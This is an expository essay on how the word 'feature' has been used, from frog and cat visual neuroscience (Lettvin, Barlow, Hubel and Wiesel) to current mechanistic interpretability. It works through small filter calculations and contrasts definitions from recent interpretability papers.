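# What "feature" has meant, from neuroscience feature detectors to the Circuits program

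## Five things the word "feature" can name

In research on artificial neural networks, a feature is, roughly, something about an input that a network picks up and uses, such as an edge in a photograph or the language of a sentence. An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple arithmetic parts that gets its settings from training on examples instead of from a programmer. Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by taking them apart, treat features as the basic parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call this a core working assumption of the field, though not a universal one.

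The word "feature" is older than interpretability research. In the mid-twentieth century, physiologists recorded from nerve cells in the eye and the brain and described some of them as feature detectors. Engineers who built machines to recognise patterns used "feature" for the measurements they took from an image before sorting it. Researchers still use the word in both senses and have added others. A small arithmetic example is enough to distinguish them.

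### A filter with nine weights

To a computer, a grey image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Let 0 be black and 1 be white. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, its weights. Take this one:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

A filter with three rows of (−1, 0, 1) multiplies each pixel in a nine-pixel patch by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. If every row of the patch is (0, 0, 1), dark except on the right, each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, and the total is 3. If the patch is uniform, the left column cancels the right one and the total is 0, however bright the patch. The filter therefore responds to a change in brightness from left to right, not to brightness itself. Girod (2013), in the image-processing lecture slides *Gradient Based Edge Detectors*, lists it as the Prewitt filter, together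 with a partner for horizontal edges whose rows are (−1, −1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

An artificial unit, also called an artificial neuron, performs this kind of sum. It usually adds a constant, the bias *b*, and then applies a simple non-linear function. One common choice turns every negative result into 0:

$$a = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,x_{ij} + b\Big)$$

Here *x* is the pixels, *w* is the weights, and *a* is the unit's activation, its output for that input. With the bias at 0, the patch above gives an activation of 3. Its mirror image, bright on the left, gives a sum of −3 and therefore an activation of 0. Units that process the same input in parallel form a layer, and their activations are the input to the next layer.

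Convolution means sliding one filter across the whole image and recording the result at each position. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that the name is slightly wrong, because strict convolution flips the filter before multiplying and the networks don't. Since the weights are learned, a network that did flip the filter would learn a flipped version of it, and the outputs would be the same.

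Each output of the filter depends on nine pixels, which are its receptive field. With a second layer of 3×3 filters on top of the first, each output of the second layer depends on a square of 25 pixels. The term "receptive field" comes from physiology. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Sherrington coined it for the area of the body surface where a stimulus could set off a reflex, and Hartline extended it to light falling on the retina.

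The arithmetic has a counterpart in physiology too. A nerve cell sends out brief electrical pulses, and the number of pulses per second is its firing rate. *Firing-rate based network modeling of the dLGN circuit*, which concerns a relay station between eye and cortex, gives the usual mathematical description of how such a rate depends on what is in front of the eye:

$$R(\mathbf{r},t)=\int d\tau \int d^2r'\; W(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}',\tau)\,S(\mathbf{r}',t-\tau)$$

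*S* is the light at each place and moment, *W* is the cell's weighting of places and delays, and *R* is the response of a cell whose receptive field is centred at **r**. Apart from the delays, this is the same calculation as the filter's, which multiplies brightness by weights and adds up the results, but with an integral in place of the sum. The formula holds only if the cell is linear, which is an assumption. The similarity probably helps explain why vocabulary has passed so easily between the two fields.

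### One filter, five referents

When someone says that a network "has a vertical-edge feature", the word "feature" could mean the edge itself, the boundary in the picture between a dark region and a bright one. That edge exists whether or not a network processes the picture.

"Feature" can also name the unit, a part of the network that has nine weights and a bias. Deleting the unit would not change the edges in any picture.

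An engineer of the older school would more likely use "feature" to mean the number 3. In that tradition, a program computes measurements from the image and passes them to a classifier, the component that determines whether the picture shows a face or a letter H. The measurements are the features, which this report calls input features to distinguish them from the other meanings. Girod's slides show how much such a number can depend on the designer's choices. Girod squares the outputs of the horizontal and vertical filters, adds the squares, and marks an edge wherever the total exceeds a threshold. The slides show the same photograph with thresholds of 900, 4500 and 7200, and less of the picture is marked as edge as the threshold rises.

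"Feature" can also name a function, the rule that assigns a number to every possible patch. A function is distinct from a unit, because a convolutional layer computes the same function at every position in the image, and units in two separately trained networks can compute the same function. When people talk about what a network has learned, they often mean a function in this sense. Dive into Deep Learning gives a small example. It first applies a hand-made edge filter with just two weights, (1, −1), to a picture of six by eight pixels with a black band down the middle. It then starts again from random weights, supplies only the picture and the correct outputs, and lets a training procedure adjust the weights ten times. In one run they end up at about (1.04, −0.93). The demonstration is modest, because the hand-made filter produced the "correct outputs". A network that learns to classify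 photographs gets only the photographs' labels as correct outputs, and researchers have to inspect it to find out whether it has formed an edge filter along the way.

For the last referent, a direction, one unit is not enough. Put Girod's two filters side by side as a layer of two units with no bias, and add their activations:

| Rows of the patch | Vertical-edge unit | Horizontal-edge unit | Sum |
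|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0,1), (0,0,1), (0,0,1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0,0,0), (0,0,0), (1,1,1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The patch in the bottom row has a diagonal edge. Each unit responds to it less strongly than to its own kind of edge, but the sum of their activations is higher than for any of the other patches. No patch with brightness between 0 and 1 can raise the sum above 4. If the two activations are plotted as a point on a plane, the diagonal edge lies on the line halfway between the axes. That line is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer, here with weights (1, 1). A single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight, such as (1, 0). Many researchers who study language models now look for features among directions instead of single units.

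The word "feature" can switch between these referents even within the common term "feature map", which names the grid of activations that one filter produces across an image. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that the grid can be regarded as the learned representations, or features, passed to the next layer, so the features are the numbers. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains that high values in the same grid usually indicate the presence of a feature the filter has learned to recognise, so the feature is something in the image and the numbers are evidence of it.

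### Stimulus properties and their carriers

Of these distinctions, one does most of the work in what follows. A stimulus property is something true of the input, such as an edge at a certain angle. A carrier is the part of a brain or a network whose activity stands for that property: a cell, a unit, a direction. Philosophers of mind have long had a pair of terms for this, "content" for what a representation is about and "vehicle" for whatever does the representing. (Content is a slightly wider notion than stimulus property, because a carrier can stand for an edge on an occasion when there is no edge.)

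The philosopher Iwan Williams applied these two senses to interpretability in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, quoting two of the field's founding papers. In the 2020 Circuits essay, which made the feature its basic unit of analysis, features are mostly parts of the network that "are connected by weights". But the same essay also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of a dog. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues mostly uses "feature" for something a neuron responds to, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but it also calls curve detectors, which are parts of the network, a feature. Williams and colleagues also say that researchers across the field sometimes use "feature" for an internal component and sometimes for a property of an input.

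"Feature" can name both a property and the unit that carries it without causing confusion, as in "the edge feature is active." The ambiguity matters when counting features. The two senses would be interchangeable if each property had exactly one unit and each unit exactly one property. That is not the case in the table above, where the diagonal edge has no unit of its own and the activity that signals it is spread over two. Some units also respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. The number of features in a layer may therefore depend on whether one counts units or properties.

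Separating the two also lets us ask which property a carrier stands for. The nine-weight filter's name is not enough to determine this. A patch with rows of (0, 1, 1) gives 3, just like a patch with rows of (0, 0, 1), even though the edge is in a different place. A single white pixel in the right-hand column gives 1, and so does a complete edge at a third of the contrast. The original patch might also be the left side of a thin white line rather than an edge, since the filter does not cover the pixels further right. "Vertical edge" is a reasonable label for what drives the unit in ordinary pictures, but a person chose it, and "brighter on the right than on the left" fits the arithmetic better. Williams and colleagues raise the more general question of what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have proposed rival answers based on what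 activates the carrier, how it affects behaviour, or how it relates to other carriers, and these answers may disagree.

One reader of Williams's post commented that the double use was not much of a problem, since in both senses a feature is a part in a decomposition of some whole. The reader thought it was harder to keep straight whether researchers found the part by its local statistics or by its effect on the entire computation. This is a fair point, and current definitions also divide along that line.

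### What current papers mean by it

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, find that "feature" names four kinds of object in mechanistic interpretability: individual neurons; directions in a layer's activations; the elements of a dictionary, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder (a small auxiliary network) has learned in order to rewrite the activations; and the nodes of a circuit, a subnetwork that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. All four are things inside the model on which an experimenter can intervene, so this is an ambiguity among carriers rather than a confusion between property and carrier. Joshi and colleagues attribute it to real disagreement about the right level of analysis, which makes findings hard to compare across papers. They give a minimal definition of a feature as a subspace of the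 representation space, and treat whether it means anything as a separate, empirical question.

Barez, Wu and colleagues use a stricter definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, where a feature is a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. They reserve "concept" for the unit of information itself, which comes close to stipulating a separation between a property and its carrier. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines features as human-interpretable properties that activations encode, while *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines them as patterns in the input data. The latter does give related things separate names, with "feature vector" for the direction and "feature activation" for the number. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*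 (2026) uses "input features", "feature directions" and "feature activations" within a single page of background.

These differences matter even for the nine-weight unit. Suppose the next layer gives that unit a weight of zero, so that its activation never affects anything. The network has a feature there by Joshi and colleagues' definition, but not by Barez and colleagues', because changing the activation would not change the model's behaviour. In the antibody paper's usage, the feature is the edge, which the activation still encodes.

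Researchers first applied the word to nerve cells and engineers' measurements, then to the units of trained networks, and later to directions. An assumption that is safe for one of these can be false for another. An engineer who computes an input feature knows exactly what it measures because they chose the formula, but nobody knows in advance what a direction in a trained network measures. The history that follows asks which assumptions researchers carried over each time they applied the word to something new, and whether anyone checked that those assumptions still held.

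## The frog's retina and the first feature detectors, 1938 to 1969

In the 1920s, Edgar Adrian's laboratory developed methods for recording from single nerve cells, which made it possible to ask what one cell stands for. The American physiologist Haldan Keffer Hartline applied these methods to the eye. His Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction* (Hartline, 1967), describes how he and Clarence Graham began in 1931 with the horseshoe crab. The crab's optic nerve frays into thin bundles, which an experimenter can keep splitting until only one active fibre remains. A fibre is the long branch along which one cell sends its pulses. The pulses came faster in brighter light, so the firing rate in the crab was roughly a measure of the light's intensity.

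Hartline found more varied responses in the frog. He lifted small bundles of fibres from the surface of its retina and again split them down to single fibres. These fibres belong to ganglion cells, the last stage of processing inside the eye, and together they form the optic nerve. In recordings he published from 1938 onwards, they fell into three kinds. ON fibres fired for as long as a light was on. ON-OFF fibres fired only when it came on and when it went off. OFF fibres were silent during the light and fired a long, vigorous train of pulses once it dimmed. Each fibre responded only to light in its own receptive field, about a square millimetre of retina, and some fired when a small spot moved slightly inside that field. Kuffler (1953) noted that Ragnar Granit's group had found no fundamental difference between the types of discharge in mammals and those in the frog.

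Hartline's three names describe how a cell responds when an experimenter switches a lamp on or off. In 1953 the British physiologist Horace Barlow suggested what a cell might be for. According to Mollon (1977), in *Neural Analysis*, Barlow was the first to report frog ganglion cells that were particularly sensitive to a small object moving in the receptive field, and remarked that they could serve the frog well as "fly detectors". Barlow (1961) later developed the more general idea of a "password", a stimulus that an animal's senses must pick out because a particular action depends on it. He traced this idea to his realisation that a frog's retina is organised in a way that makes it quite unsuitable for the tasks we use our own eyes for.

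### A disc, a magnet and a photograph

In their 1959 paper *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that spots of light were the right thing to show a frog. They began with the anatomy. A frog has about a million light receptors and half a million ganglion cells, and each ganglion cell receives input from many thousands of receptors. If the eye sent the brain a point-by-point copy of the image, this wiring would waste the fine mosaic of receptors. They thought the eye might instead be picking out certain patterns. A spot of light would then be a poor test, because it has an edge, a size and a curvature as well as a brightness, and a cell might be responding to any of these.

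They compared the problem to learning the code of a man who watches the clouds and reports to a weather station. If the code has words only for the kinds of things one sees in the sky, nobody will learn it by flashing lights at him. They also had some evidence from their own laboratory, where A. Andrew had begun the project. He had reported in 1957 that some elements in the frog's brain fired when a spot moved, even when the spot was so dim that switching it on and off had no effect.

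So they decided to show the frog things that might matter to it, guided partly by its habits. A frog will starve among motionless food, but it will leap at almost any moving object the size of an insect or worm, including a bit of dangled meat. In the experiments, the frog lay on a cork platform under a moist cloth, which kept it still. An electrode recorded from either the optic nerve or the tectum, the part of the brain where the nerve's fibres end. An aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, matte grey on the inside, stood in front of one eye. Small magnets held discs, strips and other objects against the inner surface, and an experimenter moved them by hand with a larger magnet on the outside.

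Lettvin and colleagues sorted the fibres into four groups and called what each group did an "operation" on the image. They gave sizes in degrees of visual angle.

| Operation | What made the fibre fire | Receptive field | Speed of the pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast detection | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than the background, moving in and stopping | About 2° | 20–50 cm per second |
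| Net convexity detection | A small dark object moving in the field | About 7° in one example | 20–50 cm per second |
| Moving-edge detection | Any distinguishable edge, but only while it moved | About 12° | About 2 m per second |
| Net dimming detection | A fall in light, counting most at the centre | About 15° | 10 m per second |

Fibres of the first two kinds outnumbered those of the last two by thirty to one. A small remaining group measured darkness over a wide area, which is probably why Barlow later counted five classes rather than four.

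The contrast fibres did not respond when the general lighting went on or off. But when the light came on over a scene that already had a sharp edge in the receptive field, they gave exactly the response Hartline had reported for ON fibres. Since a small spot of light has an edge, Hartline's recordings fit "the light is on" and "there is an edge here" equally well, and it took a different set of stimuli to separate the two.

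None of the four operations depended much on the level of light. When the experimenters dimmed the lamp to less than a three-hundredth of its full strength, so that they could barely see the object themselves, the fibres responded in much the same way. In the horseshoe crab, by contrast, the firing rate followed the intensity of the light.

The anatomy also gave some reason to think that the four groups were real and not just the experimenters' way of sorting the fibres. The fibres of each group end in their own layer of the tectum, and each layer contains a complete map of the retina. About three months after the team cut an optic nerve, the fibres had grown back to the right layers. The first two groups were less clearly separated, though. Some convexity fibres responded well to very slightly curved edges, and others behaved rather like edge detectors, although they never responded to a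 straight edge.

Lettvin and colleagues considered the convexity fibres the most remarkable in the nerve. Such a fibre fired when an object no more than 3° across moved through its field. If the object stopped inside the field, the fibre kept firing for a long time, but a tenth of a second of general darkness ended the response permanently, even if the object was still there. When a dark square 8° on a side entered a field 7° wide, the fibre responded well if a corner came in first but not at all if an edge did. Jerky motion produced a stronger response than smooth motion. The object did not have to be much darker than its background if its outline was sharp. A disc that faded gradually into the grey around it produced a much weaker response than a uniform disc only slightly darker than the grey. Light objects produced almost no response unless they cast a small shadow.

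A dotted pattern moving as a whole also had little effect, but when one dot moved against the others, the fibre responded as if that dot were alone. To show this under near-natural conditions, the team waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, seen from a frog's point of view, about seven inches from the eye, and the fibre did not respond. When they held a fly-sized object, 1° across, on the picture with a magnet and moved only the object, the response was excellent. When the object was fixed to the picture and the two moved together, the fibre again did not respond.

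### "Naming that quality"

Lettvin and colleagues said that each of these fibres measures how much a stimulus has of "that quality which excites the fiber maximally, naming that quality". To name the quality, they first looked for the kind of stimulus that produced the most activity in a fibre. They then looked for the aspect of that stimulus that mattered, by varying everything else and checking that the response changed little. The dimmed lamp and the waving photograph belong to this second step, and the definition would be much weaker without them.

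A full measurement was impractical. To isolate the effect of curvature alone, they estimated, they would have had to test at least every arrangement of three spots, moving in a great variety of ways. They preferred instead to define each operation as simply as possible and look for its mechanism in the cells that send signals to the ganglion cells.

This definition has two weaknesses. First, the strongest stimulus is only the strongest of those the experimenters tried, and a person still has to name it, just as a person chose "vertical edge" for the nine-weight filter. Second, the phrase "how much" implies that the firing rate rises with the amount of the quality. For convexity, this holds over part of the range. Firing increased with the curvature of the object's outline until the object was about half as wide as the field. But once objects shrank below about 1°, the response to their crossing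 the field began to fall, even though their outlines were more sharply curved. If the fibre measures anything in the way the definition requires, "convexity" is not quite the right name for it.

Near the end of the paper, Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they had been tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers", because the operations seemed more like perception than sensation. After reviewing the fibre's behaviour again, they asked, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?" They were more careful in their summary, where they warned that "our interpretation applies only to the frog".

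Barlow's "fly detectors" were a different class of cell. Lettvin and colleagues credited him with discovering that ON-OFF cells are extremely sensitive to movement, and they identified those cells with their own moving-edge detectors. These respond to black on white or white on black, and the length of the edge has little effect on their response. So within six years, physiologists had proposed an insect as the natural stimulus for two kinds of cell in the same retina that respond to different things.

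Barlow, Hill and Levick largely agreed with Lettvin's ideas, but wrote in a 1964 paper that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014). They called their own cells "directionally selective", a term that describes the cells' response but not how the animal uses it.

It is unclear when "bug perceiver" became "bug detector", but the newer name seems to have spread mainly through teaching. Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes* heads its account of the 1959 experiments "Bug Detectors", and the University of Edinburgh's *Inf1 CG, VMA lecture 3* counts bug detectors among the "frog feature detectors". Laboratory researchers have been more conservative in their terminology. *Adaptation-Dependent Synchronous Activity Contributes to Receptive Field Size Change*, a 2012 study of bullfrogs, still sorts ganglion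 cells into dimming, moving-edge, contrast and convexity detectors.

### Bugs, or small dark things that move

The 1959 experiments support describing the cell as a detector of small, dark objects with sharp outlines that move relative to their background. They cannot show that it detects bugs as such, because nobody compared an insect with something else of the same size, darkness and movement. The published records come from discs, squares and strips, and a black disc on a magnet was enough to make the fibre fire.

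The shorter name, "bug", can still be defended, because most things around a pond that fit the long description are probably insects, and a frog that snaps at them gets fed. Someone who thinks a carrier stands for whatever its activity helps the animal find may prefer "bug", while someone who goes by what sets the carrier off will prefer the long description. Recording from the fibre won't decide between these views, which are two of the rival philosophical answers mentioned earlier. But the cell's usefulness to an insect-eater is weaker evidence than it looks. Mollon points out that cells like Barlow's "fly detectors" later turned up in the retinas of many vertebrates, including primates.

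Later work on toads also cast doubt on the name's implication that the retina determines whether something is prey. O.-J. Grüsser found that no class of retinal ganglion cell in frogs or toads met the criterion for a prey-specific detector. Jörg-Peter Ewert, a German neurobiologist, then looked for where prey is distinguished from other things.

Ewert moved black cardboard shapes past toads at a constant speed and counted how often the animals tried to catch them. He began with a small square. When he lengthened it in the direction of travel, so that it moved like a worm, the toads tried to catch it more often, within limits. When he lengthened it across the direction of travel, so that the same strip moved upright, they lost interest. The toad's response thus depends on how shape and movement are related, not on either alone.

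Retinal cells responded to the object's area and its extent across the direction of travel. Their responses carried information the toad needed, but none of these cells distinguished worms from upright strips as the animal did. Certain cells in the tectum, which Ewert labelled T5.2, came much closer. When a strip of 2.5 by 20 millimetres travelled lengthwise in view of a freely moving toad, such a cell fired a strong burst just before the toad turned towards the strip. When the same strip travelled upright, the cell fired very weakly and the toad did not turn.

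Ewert then damaged the pretectum, a neighbouring region that inhibits the tectum. The same T5.2 cell now fired strongly at the upright strip, and the toad turned towards that strip too. The cell's selectivity had depended on inhibition from outside the retina. Other comparisons also suggest that processing beyond the retina shapes the tectal cells' responses. In freely moving toads, the retinal cells were sensitive to the angle an object fills, whereas the tectal cells were sensitive to its real size, which distinguishes a nearby fly from a distant heron that fills the same angle. T5.2 cells also barely responded in toads that had eaten their fill.

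Ewert's findings in toads may not hold for frogs, since he found that the rule for prey varies between species. Dicke and Roth proposed a competing account, based on salamanders, in which three streams of information from the retina stay separate through the tectum and meet only in the brainstem. But on that account too, the animal has to combine several streams before it can tell prey from other things. Lettvin and colleagues had suggested something similar in 1959. They wrote that a tectal cell whose branches run through all four layers receives all four operations for the same place in the image, and that the brain could use this "fourfold signature" to find the outline of an object. If anything in a frog represents the property "bug", it may be a combination of fibres.

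### A term from pattern recognition

The frog paper appeared in an engineering journal, the *Proceedings of the IRE*. In the acknowledgements, Lettvin and colleagues thanked Oliver Selfridge, who designed the pattern-recognising program Pandemonium. They wrote that his experiments with machines "helped drive us to this work" and that his criticism helped to shape it. Engineers trying to make machines recognise letters had learned that raw brightness is a poor starting point. Lettvin and his three colleagues knew that work, and they then looked for something better than brightness in the frog's optic nerve.

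In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), Barlow wrote that the frog's cells were performing what engineers called "feature extraction", which people were coming to recognise in 1959 as a necessary first step in more complex pattern recognition. Applied to a retina, the term is a hypothesis about what the cells contribute to some later step, and experimenters still have to find out whether anything uses what the cells measure.

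When physiologists of this period used "feature" for what a cell picks out, they meant something about the stimulus. They called the thing that responded to it a fibre, unit, cell or detector. Later writers often lost this distinction. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that each fibre measures "a certain feature of the whole distribution of light". Hartline wrote that receptors favour certain features of the information they collect. Barlow's "trigger feature" is the pattern that makes a cell fire, such as movement in a particular direction.

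Barlow also admitted that he had nearly made one of Lettvin's discoveries. When he and Hartline first heard that some frog ganglion cells responded to movement in one direction and not the other, neither of them believed much of it. Then Barlow remembered some "funny" results from his own experiments. A few years earlier he had wondered whether each eye's cells responded only to the direction of movement that makes a frog follow a moving scene with that eye. They didn't, so he dropped the idea. Some cells had seemed to favour a direction, but usually not the one he was looking for, and his apparatus could not easily produce smooth movement in many directions. He had also been preoccupied with how cells distinguish a faint signal from noise, which led him to measure responses to amounts of light.

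### The veto in the rabbit's retina

Barlow became fully convinced only in 1963, when he and R. M. Hill found such cells in the rabbit. Each cell fires vigorously when something crosses its receptive field in one direction, called the preferred direction, and responds little or not at all to movement in the opposite, or null, direction. Different cells have different preferred directions. A cell's preferred direction is the same for a black spot as for a white one, and it cannot be predicted from a map of where the cell responds to a stationary light going on or off.

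Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, first ruled out the eye's optics as the cause of direction selectivity. The effect persisted with lenses that put the image out of focus by more than ten dioptres, and two cells at the same place on the retina could prefer opposite directions. Barlow and Levick then moved a black-and-white border behind a progressively narrower slit. In ten cells, the difference between the two directions persisted until the slit was between 6 and 24 minutes of arc wide (0.1° to 0.4°), while a whole receptive field is several degrees across. The mechanism must therefore sit in small subunits, which they thought the retina might repeat a dozen times or more within one field.

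They considered two designs for a subunit. In one, a delayed signal from the first place that the object crosses arrives together with the signal from the second, and the cell fires only if it gets both. In the other, each place sends an inhibitory signal sideways, in the null direction, and this blocks the response from its neighbour. Take three neighbouring places A, B and C, with A to C as the preferred direction. The second design has this rule for B:

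$$\text{output}_B(t) = B(t)\ \text{ and not }\ C(t-\Delta)$$

An object travelling from A to C reaches B before C, so B's signal has gone through by the time C sends its inhibition. An object travelling from C to A reaches C first, and C's inhibition is still present when the object reaches B, so B's signal fails. Inhibition that lasts longer than excitation is enough to produce the delay Δ, without any special component.

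To choose between the designs, Barlow and Levick lit two narrow slits one after the other and counted pulses. In one test, with the slits 8 minutes of arc apart, one slit alone gave an average of 5 pulses when it came on, and the other alone gave 4. If the slits had no effect on each other, lighting them in sequence should give 9. The null order gave 2. A mechanism that only enhanced the response to the preferred order could not have lowered the count so far below 9, so there had to be inhibition. The preferred order gave 13, so there was also some enhancement, but Barlow and Levick judged it the less important effect.

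The veto also explains some odd behaviour. A spot that moved in the null direction without stopping produced no pulses. If it paused halfway and then went on, the cell fired a burst at the restart, presumably because the inhibition had died away during the pause. Very slow movement in the null direction, at about 0.7° per second, also produced some pulses.

Barlow and Levick suggested that horizontal cells, which run sideways through the retina, deliver the veto, but they called this tentative. The veto scheme has lasted longer than that suggestion. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, a 2017 study of fruit flies, names the Barlow–Levick detector as one of the two main competing models of motion detection. The other, the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, enhances the response to motion in the preferred direction.

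"Directionally selective" is a better-supported label than "bug detector" because an experimenter can move the same spot along the same path in both directions, changing the order of events but not the spot's size, brightness or position. There was no such pair of stimuli for testing whether a cell detected bugs.

For Barlow the veto also had a general lesson. The hard part of recognising a pattern, he argued in 1969, is to avoid responding to the many things that share some of its features. He wrote the logic of a recognising cell in roughly this form, where each *E* is a class of inputs that fires some cell at the previous stage:

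$$E_{\text{next}} = (E_1 \text{ or } E_2 \text{ or } \dots)\ \text{ and not }\ (E_a \text{ or } E_b \text{ or } \dots)$$

The first bracket makes the cell general, for example by letting it respond to its pattern in several positions. The second keeps the cell from responding to patterns that only resemble its own. Barlow knew the formula was inadequate in at least one respect, because it treats each cell as either firing or silent, and real cells fire at many different rates.

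### What the firing rate measures

A trigger feature is either present or absent, but a neuron's firing rate varies. Barlow suggested that the rate signals how certain it is, given the evidence reaching the receptors, that the feature is present.

Barlow's example was a white swing door in a dark house, with a black space behind it. Someone walking towards it has to decide whether to put out a hand. The decision depends on how likely the door is to be shut at that hour, and on how much it hurts to walk into it. The eyes can supply only how probable the light now reaching them would be if the door were shut, and how probable if it were open. He thought it was more useful for a cell to send probabilities of this kind than the amount of light, since the brain could combine them directly with what it already knew.

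For the simplest trigger feature, an increase in light, he worked out what an ideal cell would do. It would start from the hypothesis that nothing has changed and calculate how improbable the latest catch of light would then be:

$$\text{signal} = -\log P(\text{at least } n \text{ quanta} \mid \text{no change in the light})$$

A quantum is the smallest unit of light a receptor can absorb. Suppose a cell has adapted to an average of 10 quanta per unit of time and 15 now arrive. Chance alone would produce 15 or more about 8 per cent of the time, and the signal, which is the negative base-10 logarithm of that probability, is 1.1. If the average was 100 and 150 arrive, chance would produce that many or more only about twice in a million, and the signal is 5.7. The same proportional increase is therefore much stronger evidence of a change when the light is bright. To calculate the probability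 that the light has changed, one would also need to know how often lights change, and Barlow deliberately left that step to the rest of the brain.

On this reading, a higher firing rate means better evidence of the movement, whereas in the frog paper it meant that the stimulus had more of the quality. One of Levick's recordings from the rabbit is an example. A spot ten times brighter than its background crossed the field in the preferred direction, first against a dim background and then against brighter ones. The cell's preferred direction stayed the same, but it fired more vigorously at the higher light levels. The bright scenes contained no more rightward or leftward movement than the dim ones, but the extra light provided better evidence of it.

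Barlow and Levick tested this directly on only two cat ganglion cells, one ON and one OFF. They let each cell adapt to a steady light, then changed the light for 1.28 seconds. As in the calculation, the response rose more steeply at higher light levels, but it levelled off at an average of about 100 pulses per second, which the ideal cell's response did not. Barlow reported "some similarities and some differences", and the similarities concerned lights getting brighter or dimmer. He did not calculate the corresponding curve for direction of movement, let alone for anything as complicated as a bug. In 1969 he wrote only that the graded responses "may signal" certainty. Three years later he included the idea, without the "may", among five "speculative dogmas" about single neurons, as The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* records.

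## Hubel and Wiesel's cortical cells and the label "edge detector", 1959 to 1977

In mammals, most signals from the retina reach the visual cortex, at the back of the brain's folded outer layer, through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus. By the late 1950s, Stephen Kuffler had found that the cat's retinal ganglion cells have round receptive fields with two parts. In an on-centre cell, light in the middle of the field raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it. In an off-centre cell, the effects are reversed. Cells in the relay turned out to have the same two kinds of field.

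Recordings from the cortex were harder to interpret. Richard Jung's group in Freiburg had recorded from single cells there while flashing diffuse light, and about half of the cells did not respond. The group thought these silent cells might act as a brake that prevents epileptic activity. David Hubel, a neurologist at an army research institute in Washington, also found silent cells. He recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that when he waved his hand in front of the cat, one of these cells fired when the hand moved left and another when it moved right. He also tried up and down, but did not think to try oblique movement. He came to believe that the silent cells were cortical cells, and that the responses to diffuse light came from fibres arriving from the relay nucleus.

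### The edge of a glass slide

In 1958 Hubel joined Torsten Wiesel in Kuffler's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. They started with an instrument built for studying the retina, which projected small spots into one eye. To make a dark spot, they slid in a piece of glass with a metal disc glued to it. In their third or fourth experiment, one cell responded only vaguely for hours, then suddenly fired briskly. They eventually realised that it fired when they pushed the glass into its slot, because the edge of the glass cast a faint shadow that moved across the retina, and that the spots were irrelevant. The cell responded only when the shadow was within about 30° of its preferred angle. They worked on that one cell for about nine hours before stopping to rest.

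In *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain's Visual Pathways to Light*, Jaekl attributes this to luck. Hubel disagreed, pointing out that two other groups had missed the effect because they were too methodical. One had built a device to make horizontal bars, and the other had built one to make vertical bars. Barlow's apparatus had similarly hindered his study of movement in the frog.

*Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959), the first full paper, reports on 24 cats under light anaesthesia. A muscle relaxant kept the cats' eyes still but also made artificial respiration necessary. Hubel and Wiesel recorded the pulses of single cells with a sharpened tungsten wire while they shone spots and slits of light into the eye or onto a screen. They recorded from several hundred cells but based their findings on 45, each studied for two to nine hours.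 *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) reports on 303 cells from 40 cats. By then they were using a slide projector, which they moved by hand, and stimuli cut out of cardboard. Hubel says they varied the geometry of the stimulus systematically but did not quantify its duration, speed or intensity.

### Simple, complex and hypercomplex cells

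A map made with small spots of light showed that one cell from the 1959 paper had a narrow upright strip in its field where light excited it and a region on each side where light inhibited it. This layout explains the cell's responses to four stimuli. A vertical slit of light, 1° by 8°, made the cell fire strongly because it fell on the strip alone. The same slit laid horizontally across the middle had no effect because it covered a little of the strip and much more of the regions on each side. A spot 1° across in the middle of the field made the cell fire weakly, and a spot 8° across, covering the whole field, had no effect.

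In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel called a field like this "simple", and 233 of their 303 cells had one. A simple field has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light add up within a region, the two kinds of region oppose each other, and the map predicts, at least roughly, how the cell will respond to other shapes. Some simple fields had just two regions side by side, much like the negative left column and positive right column of the nine-weight filter. The best stationary stimulus for these cells was a light-dark border exactly over the line between the regions.

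The other 70 cells had "complex" fields, and the map did not predict their responses. One responded to a thin horizontal slit anywhere in a field 3° across. It fired when the light came on if the slit was in the lower half, and when the light went off if the slit was in the upper half. The response fell as the slit widened, and a rectangle filling either half produced almost none. A cell that simply added up the light in each half would have responded more to wider slits and most to the rectangle. Tilting the slit by a few degrees also weakened the response, even when the slit stayed within one half. Another complex cell did not respond to spots or slits but responded to a vertical edge anywhere along a stretch of about 16°. It fired when the light came on if the bright side was on the left, and when the light went off if the bright side was on the right.

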